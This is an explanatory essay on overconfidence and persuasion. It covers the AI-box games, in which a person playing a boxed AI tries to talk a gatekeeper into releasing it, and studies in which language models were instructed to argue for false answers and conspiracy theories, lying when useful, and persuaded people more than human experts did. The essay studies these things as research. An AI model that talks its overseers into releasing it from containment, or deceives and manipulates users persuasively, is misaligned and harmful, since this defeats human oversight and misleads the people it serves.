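E_A = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)]

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, a win counts as 1, and a draw counts as half. A player rated 400 points below her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or 1/11. Over 11 games she should expect about one point. The formula doesn't require her to know a single move that her opponent will play.

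Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* that many chess players remain overconfident even though their ratings are public. They surveyed 3,388 tournament players from 22 countries, who had been competing for an average of 18.8 years. On average, the players put their true ability 89 points above their ratings. About 60 percent thought their ratings were too low, four times as many as thought they were too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

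By the Elo formula, a player who thinks she is 89 points better than her rating would expect to take about 63 percent of the points from someone with the same rating, when she should expect half. Some of these players may have been right, because the rating of someone who is improving quickly can lag behind her strength. But a year later, only 11.3 percent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, while the top players judged their ability accurately.

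People who overrate themselves by only 89 points would still not expect to beat a much stronger opponent. A player who is 400 points weaker but thinks the gap is 311 would expect a score of about 0.14 instead of 0.09. She would have to overrate herself by 400 points to think the game was even. Patrick Heck seems realistic about his own games. He told APS Observer, in *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, that he "would not feel good" about playing someone rated 89 points above him.

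Ratings probably help limit overconfidence about beating a stronger opponent, but they don't remove it. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned afterwards how they had done. They knew how good they were compared with other players, and their memories of past results were unbiased. Even so, they kept predicting better results than their record suggested, and did worse than they predicted.

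Nobody has a rating for persuading or resisting persuasion, so people can make much larger errors without noticing. A gatekeeper who gives his opponent a 2 percent chance of winning is claiming the equivalent of a chess rating lead of about 676 points, usually with no record of results to support it.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky designed his game to settle a disagreement about whether people could safely keep a superhuman AI in a sealed computer where it could talk only to a human guard. He won the first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, with $10 at stake, and the second that July against David McFadzean. Afterwards he wrote rules for future games.

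The two players must talk by text for an agreed time of at least two hours. The AI player may lie but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. He may refuse for any reason or none, and may stop playing his role, as long as he keeps talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky did not try to make the game fair. If one side has no chance of winning, he regards that as a legitimate answer to the disagreement.

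Yudkowsky won his first two games but only one of the next three. Even for a random sample of five games, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for his chance of winning would run from about 15 to 95 percent, and these games were not a random sample. After the first two, his policy was to play only people who both favoured keeping an AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine how one might persuade them. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

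A player known as Tuxedage later lost his first game as the AI, then won against SoundLogic, who had volunteered partly because he couldn't imagine what argument might work on him. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* also describes a win by Tuxedage as gatekeeper. SoundLogic later said that, after some thought, he no longer stood by his decision to open the box.

Tuxedage also wrote stricter rules. Under Yudkowsky's version, a gatekeeper can read other things during the game and answer every message with a single letter. Tuxedage banned both, which should help the AI player. He still thought gatekeepers should normally win and called the exceptions "a statistical anomaly".

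After this victory, many people asked to play Tuxedage. He accepted the two who offered the most money, Alexei and an anonymous gatekeeper. Each paid 300 dollars to play and would have paid another 450 if Tuxedage had won. He reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that he lost to both. The game against Alexei took two and a half hours, and the other took five.

### Scoring the forecasts

Before each game, both players stated how likely they thought it was that Tuxedage would win. The *Brier score* measures how far such a forecast was from what happened:

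Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Tuxedage lost both games, so the outcome is 0 in every row below.

| Forecaster | Stated chance that Tuxedage would win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Alexei | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Tuxedage, against Alexei | 90% | 0.81 |
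| Anonymous gatekeeper | under 1% | under 0.0001 |
| Tuxedage, against the anonymous gatekeeper | 85% | 0.7225 |

Tuxedage's average score was about 0.77, three times as bad as if he had said 50 percent both times. The first comparison is slightly unfair to him because, after both players made their forecasts, they changed the rules in Alexei's favour by letting the gatekeeper, instead of the AI player, decide what was true in the fictional world. But Tuxedage did not blame the change, which he had thought would lower his chances only slightly, and he admitted that his previous victory had made him overconfident. This fits research by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, described by APS Observer, in which complete beginners were not overconfident but became very overconfident after a little experience.

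Tuxedage's explanations for losing also fit the research on neglecting the competition. He had expected the AI player to do all the preparation and hadn't seriously considered what a gatekeeper might do to prepare. The anonymous gatekeeper had studied his published accounts of earlier games and used them against him. Tuxedage had also assumed that knowing Alexei would help him. He concluded only afterwards that it might have handicapped them both, since Alexei knew him too. Like the students who read about the extra review sessions, he had treated something both sides shared as an advantage for himself.

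His way of choosing opponents may have made this worse. People who pay 300 dollars and risk another 450 are probably more confident than the average person, and they have more reason to prepare. Camerer and Lovallo's entrants made a similar mistake by not allowing for who would choose to compete against them.

The Brier scores don't prove that the gatekeepers' forecasts were accurate. If both gatekeepers' forecasts were right, Tuxedage had at least a 97 percent chance of losing both games. His own forecasts implied only a 1.5 percent chance, so the results are strong evidence against them. But if he had a 30 percent chance of winning each game, he would still have lost both 49 percent of the time. The results therefore favor the gatekeepers' forecasts by only about two to one over the possibility that the gatekeepers were badly overconfident and held out anyway.

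### Why the winners changed their minds

Both gatekeepers later thought they had been overconfident. Alexei wrote that he had come close to losing a couple of times and would have lost under the original rules. He had believed he couldn't lose because he couldn't imagine an argument that could persuade him, which he later called a terrible way to estimate his chance of losing. The anonymous gatekeeper had expected the game to be trivial for anyone who didn't take it seriously. He said he had saved himself just in time and might well have given in if Tuxedage had revealed less about how he played.

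A person can rationally become less confident after winning. Suppose a gatekeeper is 90 percent sure that his chance of losing is 2 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 40 percent. He should put his overall chance of losing at about 6 percent. He then wins narrowly. If narrow wins happen in 5 percent of games when the chance of losing is 2 percent, and in 50 percent of games when it is 40 percent, he should now think 40 percent slightly more likely than 2 percent to be his true chance of losing. His estimate for another such game should rise to about 22 percent. The Brier score doesn't reflect this because it is the same for a narrow win as for an easy one.

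However, the two men's impressions of how close they came are not very reliable evidence. People often misjudge what influenced them, and a player who has paid 300 dollars for an intense evening may want to believe he faced a strong opponent. Tuxedage himself suggested this might explain why his gatekeepers were so impressed.

The gatekeepers may have overcorrected as well. After their games, Alexei gave Tuxedage an 80 percent chance of beating an average person, and the anonymous gatekeeper said 90 percent. By then Tuxedage had won only one of his four games as the AI. His opponents may have been harder to persuade than average, since most people don't volunteer for such a game, but that is weak support for such high estimates. Alexei had also believed that more AI players had won than really had, and he later put the number of people who had ever done so at three.

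### Who plays and who reports

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game in which the player, Datawitch, began about as confident as Alexei but lost. Datawitch had told a housemate, Ra, that there was no way to lose, and couldn't imagine being beaten by someone of roughly equal ability. About four hours later, Datawitch released the AI, ending the game. The players had put up no money and had not registered the game publicly beforehand.

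Alexei and Datawitch had relied on the same poor argument. One won and the other lost, so failing to imagine defeat doesn't guarantee victory, but these games don't show that it predicts defeat either. A forecast of a 2 percent chance of losing could have been right for Alexei and far too low for Datawitch, who faced a different opponent with much more personal knowledge.

The published games can't show how often gatekeepers lose, partly because players choose which games to report. In a comment on Datawitch's post, one person who had won easily as gatekeeper wondered whether other winners also kept quiet about results that seemed predictable. Suppose AI players win 5 of every 100 games, and people report every AI victory but only a tenth of the other games. Readers would see 5 AI victories and about 10 defeats, and might conclude that the AI wins a third of the time.

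Another problem is that gatekeepers know they aren't releasing a dangerous machine, and many of them worry about AI and might not mind a result that makes other people worry too. This could make them easier to persuade than someone guarding a real AI. But a real AI could have far more than a few hours and far more ability than Tuxedage or Ra. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

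Secrecy makes all of this harder to check, because outsiders can't see whether the gatekeeper tried to win or whether the players broke the rule against real bribes. Yudkowsky's reason for it is that people who read the conversation would say they wouldn't have fallen for that particular argument, and so convince themselves that they were safe. He is probably right, since they would be treating one argument that wouldn't work on them as proof that no argument would. Datawitch adds that players wouldn't speak freely if they expected strangers to read the conversation.

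Tuxedage's games are somewhat better documented. Another person read the logs of his game against SoundLogic and confirmed that the players followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous game. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted reader also report whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper, or whether the gatekeeper had given in to publicise the danger of AI. Outsiders could then rule out some other explanations for the result without seeing the conversation.

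Other commenters were so confident that they offered to bet on themselves as gatekeepers. One was willing to risk 10,000 dollars to win 1,000. Leaving aside the pleasure of playing, that bet is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the chance of losing is below 1 in 11, the same fraction that the Elo formula gives a player rated 400 points lower. Such bets would test the claim only over many games. In 50 games, a 2 percent chance of losing would produce about one AI victory, and a 10 percent chance about five. After a single game, a gatekeeper with either chance of losing would most likely have won and felt that their confidence was justified.

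## What being convinced by a skilled arguer is worth as evidence

Losing an argument is not always a mistake, because the better arguer may be right. A gatekeeper wins by saying no whatever he hears, but a patient whose surgeon argues for an operation wants to know whether the operation is a good idea. If the speaker is skilled enough, being convinced of a claim may be almost no evidence that it is true.

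### Why an argument can convince without informing

The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the chance of seeing it if a claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. When the evidence is that a speaker has convinced the listener, the ratio is

P(convinced | true) ÷ P(convinced | false)

"Convinced" here means only that she finds the argument compelling. To work out how strongly to believe the claim, she multiplies her prior odds by the ratio.

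Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. An ordinary advocate would convince her 80 percent of the time if the claim were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. If this advocate convinces her, she should multiply her odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes them even and gives the claim a 50 percent chance. A brilliant advocate would convince her 95 percent of the time if the claim were true and 90 percent of the time if it were false. If this advocate convinces her, she should multiply her odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which gives the claim about a 21 percent chance.

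The same figures are easier to see as a count of 100 such claims, of which 20 are true and 80 are false.

| | Ordinary advocate | Brilliant advocate |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that convince her | 16 | 19 |
| False claims that convince her | 16 | 72 |
| Share of convincing claims that are true | 50% | 21% |

A listener feels just as convinced by a brilliant advocate as by an ordinary one. In both cases she has looked for a flaw in the argument and found none. The difference is how she would have reacted if each advocate had argued for a false claim, and she can't learn that even by carefully studying the argument she heard.

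People who overestimate how hard they are to fool will therefore be too confident in a claim after someone convinces them of it. If the listener believes that the brilliant advocate could convince her of a false claim only 20 percent of the time, she will put the probability that the claim is true at 54 percent instead of 21.

Often the listener won't know how skilled the speaker is. If she thinks the ordinary and the brilliant advocate are equally likely, being convinced should bring her confidence in the claim to about 28 percent. She should also be 74 percent sure that the speaker is the brilliant advocate, because he convinces people much more often.

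### A persuader whose ratio is close to one

These numbers are invented, but some real persuaders come close to the brilliant advocate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. Chance could easily explain the difference in size between these two effects.

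A separate fact-checking model classified 91 percent of the theories as false, so arguing for them nearly always meant misleading people. Yet participants rated the misleading arguments as somewhat stronger than the accurate ones (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and the model as no more biased when it made them. Someone who realised that the model had shifted her belief by a typical amount had learned very little about whether it was arguing for the truth.

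Very large changes of mind were more informative. The model moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7 percent when it argued for one. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. A person who gave even odds that the model was arguing for the truth, and was then moved by at least 40 points, could reasonably raise that probability to 70 percent. The figure may not apply to other subjects, because the participants had chosen theories they were undecided about.

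In another experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for one. Being persuaded by this model was therefore much better evidence, though participants could not have told from the experience which instruction the model had received.

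### Trusting one's future opinions

A listener who knows all this can ask, before the conversation begins, how far to trust the opinion she expects to have when it ends. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person trusts it completely. His *reflection principle*, from 1984, is

P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x

If a person supposes that she will later think a claim has a 70 percent chance of being true, she should give it a 70 percent chance now. Her present probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later.

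The listener facing the ordinary advocate satisfies this. She has a 32 percent chance of being convinced, which would take her to 50 percent, and a 68 percent chance of remaining unconvinced, which would take her down to about 6 percent. The average is 20 percent, where she started. Anyone who updates correctly may expect an argument to change her mind, but she can't expect it to move her in a particular direction on average, because then she should have moved already.

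Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends the principle with the example of a weather forecaster. At six in the evening the forecaster announces a 50 percent chance of rain, but his procedures would lead him to announce less than 20 percent at eight the next morning, whatever data arrived overnight. Something is plainly wrong with his procedures. Van Fraassen had come to prefer this kind of argument to the usual one, that people who violate the principle will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

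The principle runs into trouble when people have reason to expect that their judgement will be impaired. In 1991 David Christensen gave the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who will take it tomorrow knows that she will then be sure she can fly, so under the principle she should be sure today. Maher, another philosopher, gives the more familiar example of alcohol. Anyone planning an evening of drinking is right to discount the opinions he will form while drunk. Forgetting causes a similar problem. A woman who had eggs this morning will probably be unsure of it in a year, but that is no reason to doubt it now.

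A brilliant advocate works much like Christensen's drug on a listener who takes her reactions at face value. Suppose she becomes 95 percent sure of a claim when an argument for it convinces her, and drops to 10 percent when the argument fails. If the advocate has a 91 percent chance of convincing her, her expected confidence afterwards is about 87 percent. By the reflection principle, she should believe the claim to that degree before he speaks. A more sensible conclusion is that her later belief will mostly reflect his skill.

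Van Fraassen answers such cases in two ways. If a drug or a siren's song takes away a person's control of her thinking, what she says under its influence does not count as her opinion, so the principle does not apply to it. If she keeps control, she should commit herself to changing her mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist who learns that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. The scientist should reply that, forewarned, he will take care not to mistake the inclination for a considered opinion.

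Persuasion by a skilled arguer fits neither answer well. The listener is thinking for herself, so her later opinion is her own. But a warning may not help her much, just as it did little for the people who used slanted writing assistants, because she doesn't know how large a correction to make. Van Fraassen also mentions people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains and learn to discount the pain as their condition worsens. They can learn this because they see whether it rains, while someone listening to a theory about ancient history gets no such feedback.

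A narrower principle avoids these problems. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes van Fraassen's rule as treating one's future self as an expert, and argues that a person should do so only if she is certain that the evidence she receives will be true and that she will update on it correctly. She can't be certain of the first if she is listening to a liar, or of the second if the speaker is dazzling. People who are nearly certain of both should come close to obeying van Fraassen's rule, so it remains good advice for someone consulting a reliable source such as a railway timetable.

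### Refusing to listen

If a listener can't trust her later opinion, she might decide not to hear the argument at all. In a talk in 1972, Saul Kripke presented reasoning that seems to make this the right policy for anything a person knows. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox (2016)* quotes the steps in full. Applied to a woman named Clara, who knows that her brother was in Lisbon on Friday, they run roughly as follows:

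1. If he was in Lisbon, any evidence that he was not is misleading, because it leads to a false conclusion.
2. Clara knows that he was in Lisbon and can work out the first step, so she knows that any evidence against it is misleading.
3. What she wants above all is to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
4. If she knows that an action would lead to what she most wants to avoid, she should resolve now not to take it.
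5. So she should resolve now not to let any evidence against her belief influence her.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion seems to justify a closed mind about everything one knows.

Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. If Clara sees a photograph of her brother in Madrid with Friday's newspaper, she may no longer know that he was in Lisbon. Then she also no longer knows that the photograph is misleading, so she has no right to disregard it. Kripke answered that he was talking about a resolution made in advance, while Clara still knows where her brother was. Harman's reply explains why Clara should not ignore the photograph once she has seen it, but it does not explain why she shouldn't arrange never to see it.

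Other philosophers reject step two, denying that people automatically know whatever follows from what they know. Michael Veber objects on more practical grounds that people who adopted Kripke's rule would also apply it to things they only think they know, and would then keep their mistaken beliefs. John Stuart Mill opposed censorship for a similar reason, arguing that anyone who silences an opinion assumes his own infallibility.

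*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends the conclusion instead. It argues that a person who really knows something has no need to examine the evidence against it, just as an airport guard who knows that a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous has no need to screen him. The paper grants that Veber's risk is real but sets it aside because the puzzle concerns someone who does know. This is a fair solution to the puzzle but useless as advice, because people have to decide which of their beliefs are knowledge. People judging phishing emails were often wrong even when they felt almost certain, and guards who made similar mistakes would let many dangerous passengers through.

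Kripke later added that dogmatism is sometimes rational. The best argument for it applies whenever a conversation is more likely to damage the listener's judgement than to improve it, even if she doesn't know that she is right.

### Learned helplessness about arguments

The blogger Scott Alexander makes that case from his own experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019). When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so foolish. After reading the rebuttals to the rebuttals, he was convinced again, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

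Other unorthodox historians finally freed Alexander. They also seemed to prove their theories, but the theories contradicted one another. For example, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. In effect, he had found a way to estimate P(convinced | false), which a listener can't do by studying a single argument. If five mutually incompatible theories all convince someone, at least four of them are false. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. If someone presents him with a brilliant argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

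Costello and colleagues saw something similar within a single session. One participant thought there was a 49 percent chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the model argued for this, the participant's estimate rose to 99 percent. After a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, it fell to 10 percent. Learning of the deception gave the participant good reason to end up lower, but swings this large suggest that the estimate depended mostly on the latest conversation.

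Alexander calls his policy the correct Bayesian response, because an argument carries no information if false ones are just as convincing as true ones. The reasoning is right, but it supports a milder policy than his. With a likelihood ratio of 1, a listener who gave a theory a 20 percent chance before hearing the argument should still give it 20 percent afterward. Alexander says he would not admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right, which would be justified only if he had already given the theory no chance.

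Sticking to an earlier opinion is also only as good as that opinion. Alexander notes that people who refuse to believe anything that sounds weird will, in some circles, refuse to believe that astrology doesn't work. Deferring to experts can go wrong too. A law student who commented on the essay had been studying compulsory sterilisation in the United States and found that its supporters, from the Supreme Court down, had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. Only one justice dissented when the court upheld such a law in *Buck v. Bell*, and he gave no reasons. Someone who distrusted clever arguments and followed the authorities would have accepted sterilisation, because the authorities were making the clever arguments.

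Alexander accepts some of these drawbacks. He mostly limits his policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and says he is glad that some people never adopt it, since only they can discover that a universal belief is false. He still thinks most people are better off with it. He gives the example of an engineer who has never been hurt by believing a bad argument, and who may therefore act on a really good argument for terrorism.

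### Steering a judge who makes no mistakes

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that whoever chooses what to investigate can steer even a perfectly rational listener.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order. He must report the result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

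With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With one that always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 percent. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three out of seven innocent defendants. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
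| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 out of 60, just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Her beliefs are rational throughout, ending up at 50 percent in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40. The average is 30 percent, as the reflection principle requires, and the prosecutor can't change it. But because her verdict switches at 50 percent, he can arrange for her belief to reach that level as often as possible and never exceed it, since a stronger case would gain him nothing.

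In this example, the judge gains nothing by listening to the prosecutor. If she acquitted everyone without listening, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. When she listens, she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70. An investigation that revealed the truth would have made her right every time. She would do better if she could commit in advance to demanding stronger evidence.

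Outsiders would find it hard to detect what the prosecutor had done, since knowing how often a speaker persuades people does not show how often the speaker is right. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a newcomer who knows only that a court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If prosecutors designed every investigation to maximise convictions, half of those convicted were guilty, so only 20 percent of all defendants were guilty. If every investigation revealed the truth, the figure was 40 percent.

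Real listeners are usually worse off than this judge, who never hears a lie and knows how the prosecutor selected the evidence. If she wrongly believed that his investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the same 60 people but feel certain about all of them. In *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), the economist Karthik Tadepalli asked whether the model could help people learn from persuasive AI systems. Eric Neyman replied that developers could penalise a system for withholding information, and that the harder problem was getting it to tell the truth, which is already assumed in the model. Charlie Steiner added that a real AI might get the judge to do something other than update her beliefs rationally.

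### What distrust throws away

Skilled arguers are sometimes right, so a listener who dismisses everything one tells her will miss 19 true claims out of 20. But to accept those 19, she would also have to accept 72 false ones, because she has no way of telling them apart.

The loss depends on the kind of evidence the arguer offers. In this example, a woman has 1,000 beliefs, 900 of them true. Someone argues against all 1,000, and she changes her mind whenever an argument convinces her. The advocates in the table succeed at the same rates as before. The last row is for evidence she can check herself, assuming she recognises sound evidence 99 percent of the time and accepts bad evidence 1 percent of the time.

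| What she hears | True beliefs she gives up | False beliefs she corrects | Beliefs that are right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Ordinary advocate | 180 | 80 | 800 |
| Brilliant advocate | 810 | 95 | 185 |
| Evidence she can check | 9 | 99 | 990 |

Even the ordinary advocate leaves her worse off than if she had refused to listen. That is partly her own fault, because an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 should only have lowered her confidence in each belief from 90 percent to about 69 percent, and she should have kept the belief. But when she can check the evidence, she would end up with 90 fewer correct beliefs by refusing to listen, so the objection succeeds in that case.

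When a listener can check a claim herself, the speaker's skill and motives no longer matter. If a swindler says that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, she can multiply the two numbers, and his charm won't affect the answer. She can also follow a short proof line by line, or look up whether a certain sentence appears on page 40 of a book she owns.

Many persuasive arguments only look like this. A theory of ancient history may rest on forty facts, each of which the reader can look up, but checking them won't reveal the facts that the author left out. The prosecutor's report was entirely true as well. A long proof can mislead in a similar way if the reader merely finds each step plausible, since an expert can hide a mistake where she won't notice it. Checking the supporting facts is often a poor substitute for checking the conclusion.

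Even then, the argument may be useful to her. It may alert her to a possibility she had never considered, which she can investigate using sources the arguer didn't choose. She may also have reason to act on a claim she doubts. If a persuasive stranger tells her that her kitchen smells of gas, a 21 percent chance that the claim is true is more than enough reason to open a window.

An arguer can exploit this too, by choosing claims with such high stakes that even a tiny chance that they are true seems to require action. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for the contents of a wallet. Alexander writes that he has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning and has never met anyone who lives by it.

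## How human judges fare against persuasive AI systems

A listener who can't check an argument may still be able to check the arguer's record. Someone who knows nothing about engines can notice whether her car runs after each repair, and change mechanics if it doesn't. Cameron Jones and colleagues tested whether people do the same with AI advisers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). Participants who found out the correct answer after each piece of advice learned to distrust an adviser that was always wrong. Without this *ground-truth feedback*, participants followed the always-wrong adviser about as often as one that had always been right.

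### Judging an adviser by its record

Participants first answered 30 tricky questions, each with two options, and rated their confidence in every answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the boat into the pool. On average, people got about half right, no better than chance.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the participants were students and the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer, lying if that helped. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers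 counted how many people switched to its answer.

Some people would have switched anyway, especially if they had been unsure. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as

chance of switching anyway = (1 − *c*) ÷ 2

where *c* is the participant's confidence, from 0 to 1. A person who is certain never switches, while a person with no idea picks afresh and lands on the other answer half the time.

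In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the fifth question. Their average confidence was a little over 20 percent, so about 40 percent of them would have switched anyway. The third experiment was a harder test for the adviser because it used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. That confidence averaged 95 percent, so only about 3 percent would have switched by chance.

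| Participants | Switched if the adviser had been right four times | Switched if the adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and right, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People failed to distinguish the bad adviser from the good one. The 10-point difference in the bad adviser's favor in the last row could easily be chance. Nearly half of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when an assistant that had already been wrong four times urged them to change it.

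Feedback helped people much more against the bad adviser than against the good one. In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the fifth question, whatever its record. Among people who had seen it proved right four times, 67 percent followed its wrong advice, compared with 38 percent of those who had received no feedback. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is sensible, but it makes people vulnerable to one that is honest about small matters and lies about a large one.

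Feedback didn't fully protect people from the bad adviser either. After four corrections in a row, 61 percent of the unsure participants still took its advice, significantly more than the 40 percent expected by chance. Participants seem to have trusted the adviser at first and lost that trust only when they saw it fail.

Some participants suspected something was wrong but did not act on it. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people thought the bad adviser had said incorrect things more often than the good one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. In the first experiment, people who had received feedback rated the bad adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, and most still took its advice. They also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

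Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, 42 percent of participants who talked to the adviser switched answers, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only a message stating which answer was correct. Advisers that flattered the participant in their opening message succeeded more often, but the experiment did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

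A few false answers were hard to defend. One question was about when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles every day and fills it on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54 percent of conversations. The fourth experiment used a newer model, GPT-5, and dropped the sourdough question. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had given up in 4.6 percent of the conversations in which it defended a false answer. People may not be able to rely on questioning to make a newer model give up a false answer.

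### AI systems against human persuaders

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the human advisers 65 percent. These figures include conversations in which the participant and adviser agreed from the start. Among participants who disagreed with their adviser on the first question, the AI persuaded 83 percent and the human advisers persuaded 50 percent.

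Trust in AI probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor". About half of those who had a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and they were roughly as easy to persuade as those who guessed correctly. But the human advisers were weak competition. They were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and they had to argue against their own original answer about half the time.

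The results also show how much participants could learn from being persuaded. On the last question, the AI persuaded participants 78 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Human advisers persuaded them 65 percent of the time when right and 33 percent when wrong, a ratio of about 2. A participant who initially thought the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong should therefore have put the probability that it was right at 55 percent after an AI persuaded her, and at 66 percent after a human did. Chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of adviser, but it is also what one would expect if better persuaders depend less on being right.

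In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against much stronger opponents. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a persuader who might be a person or an AI, then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

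| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | The AI systems' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They were slightly more persuasive afterwards, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, four points less than the AI systems did.

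The average shift was about 13 points, and even a small shift may change a person's answer when they have to say yes or no. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the groups that talked to humans.

The AI systems were also better at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with an AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser whose firm had worked for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

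People might resist persuasion better if they had money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose a particular answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the paid humans, both when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one.

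| | Chose Claude's answer | Chose the human persuader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude did not mislead all of the 45.7 percent, because some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer without help. The paid quiz takers also did much better than Jones's participants at telling good advice from bad. But a quiz taker's agreement was still weaker evidence that the advice was right when it came from Claude (a ratio of 1.9) than when it came from a human (2.4).

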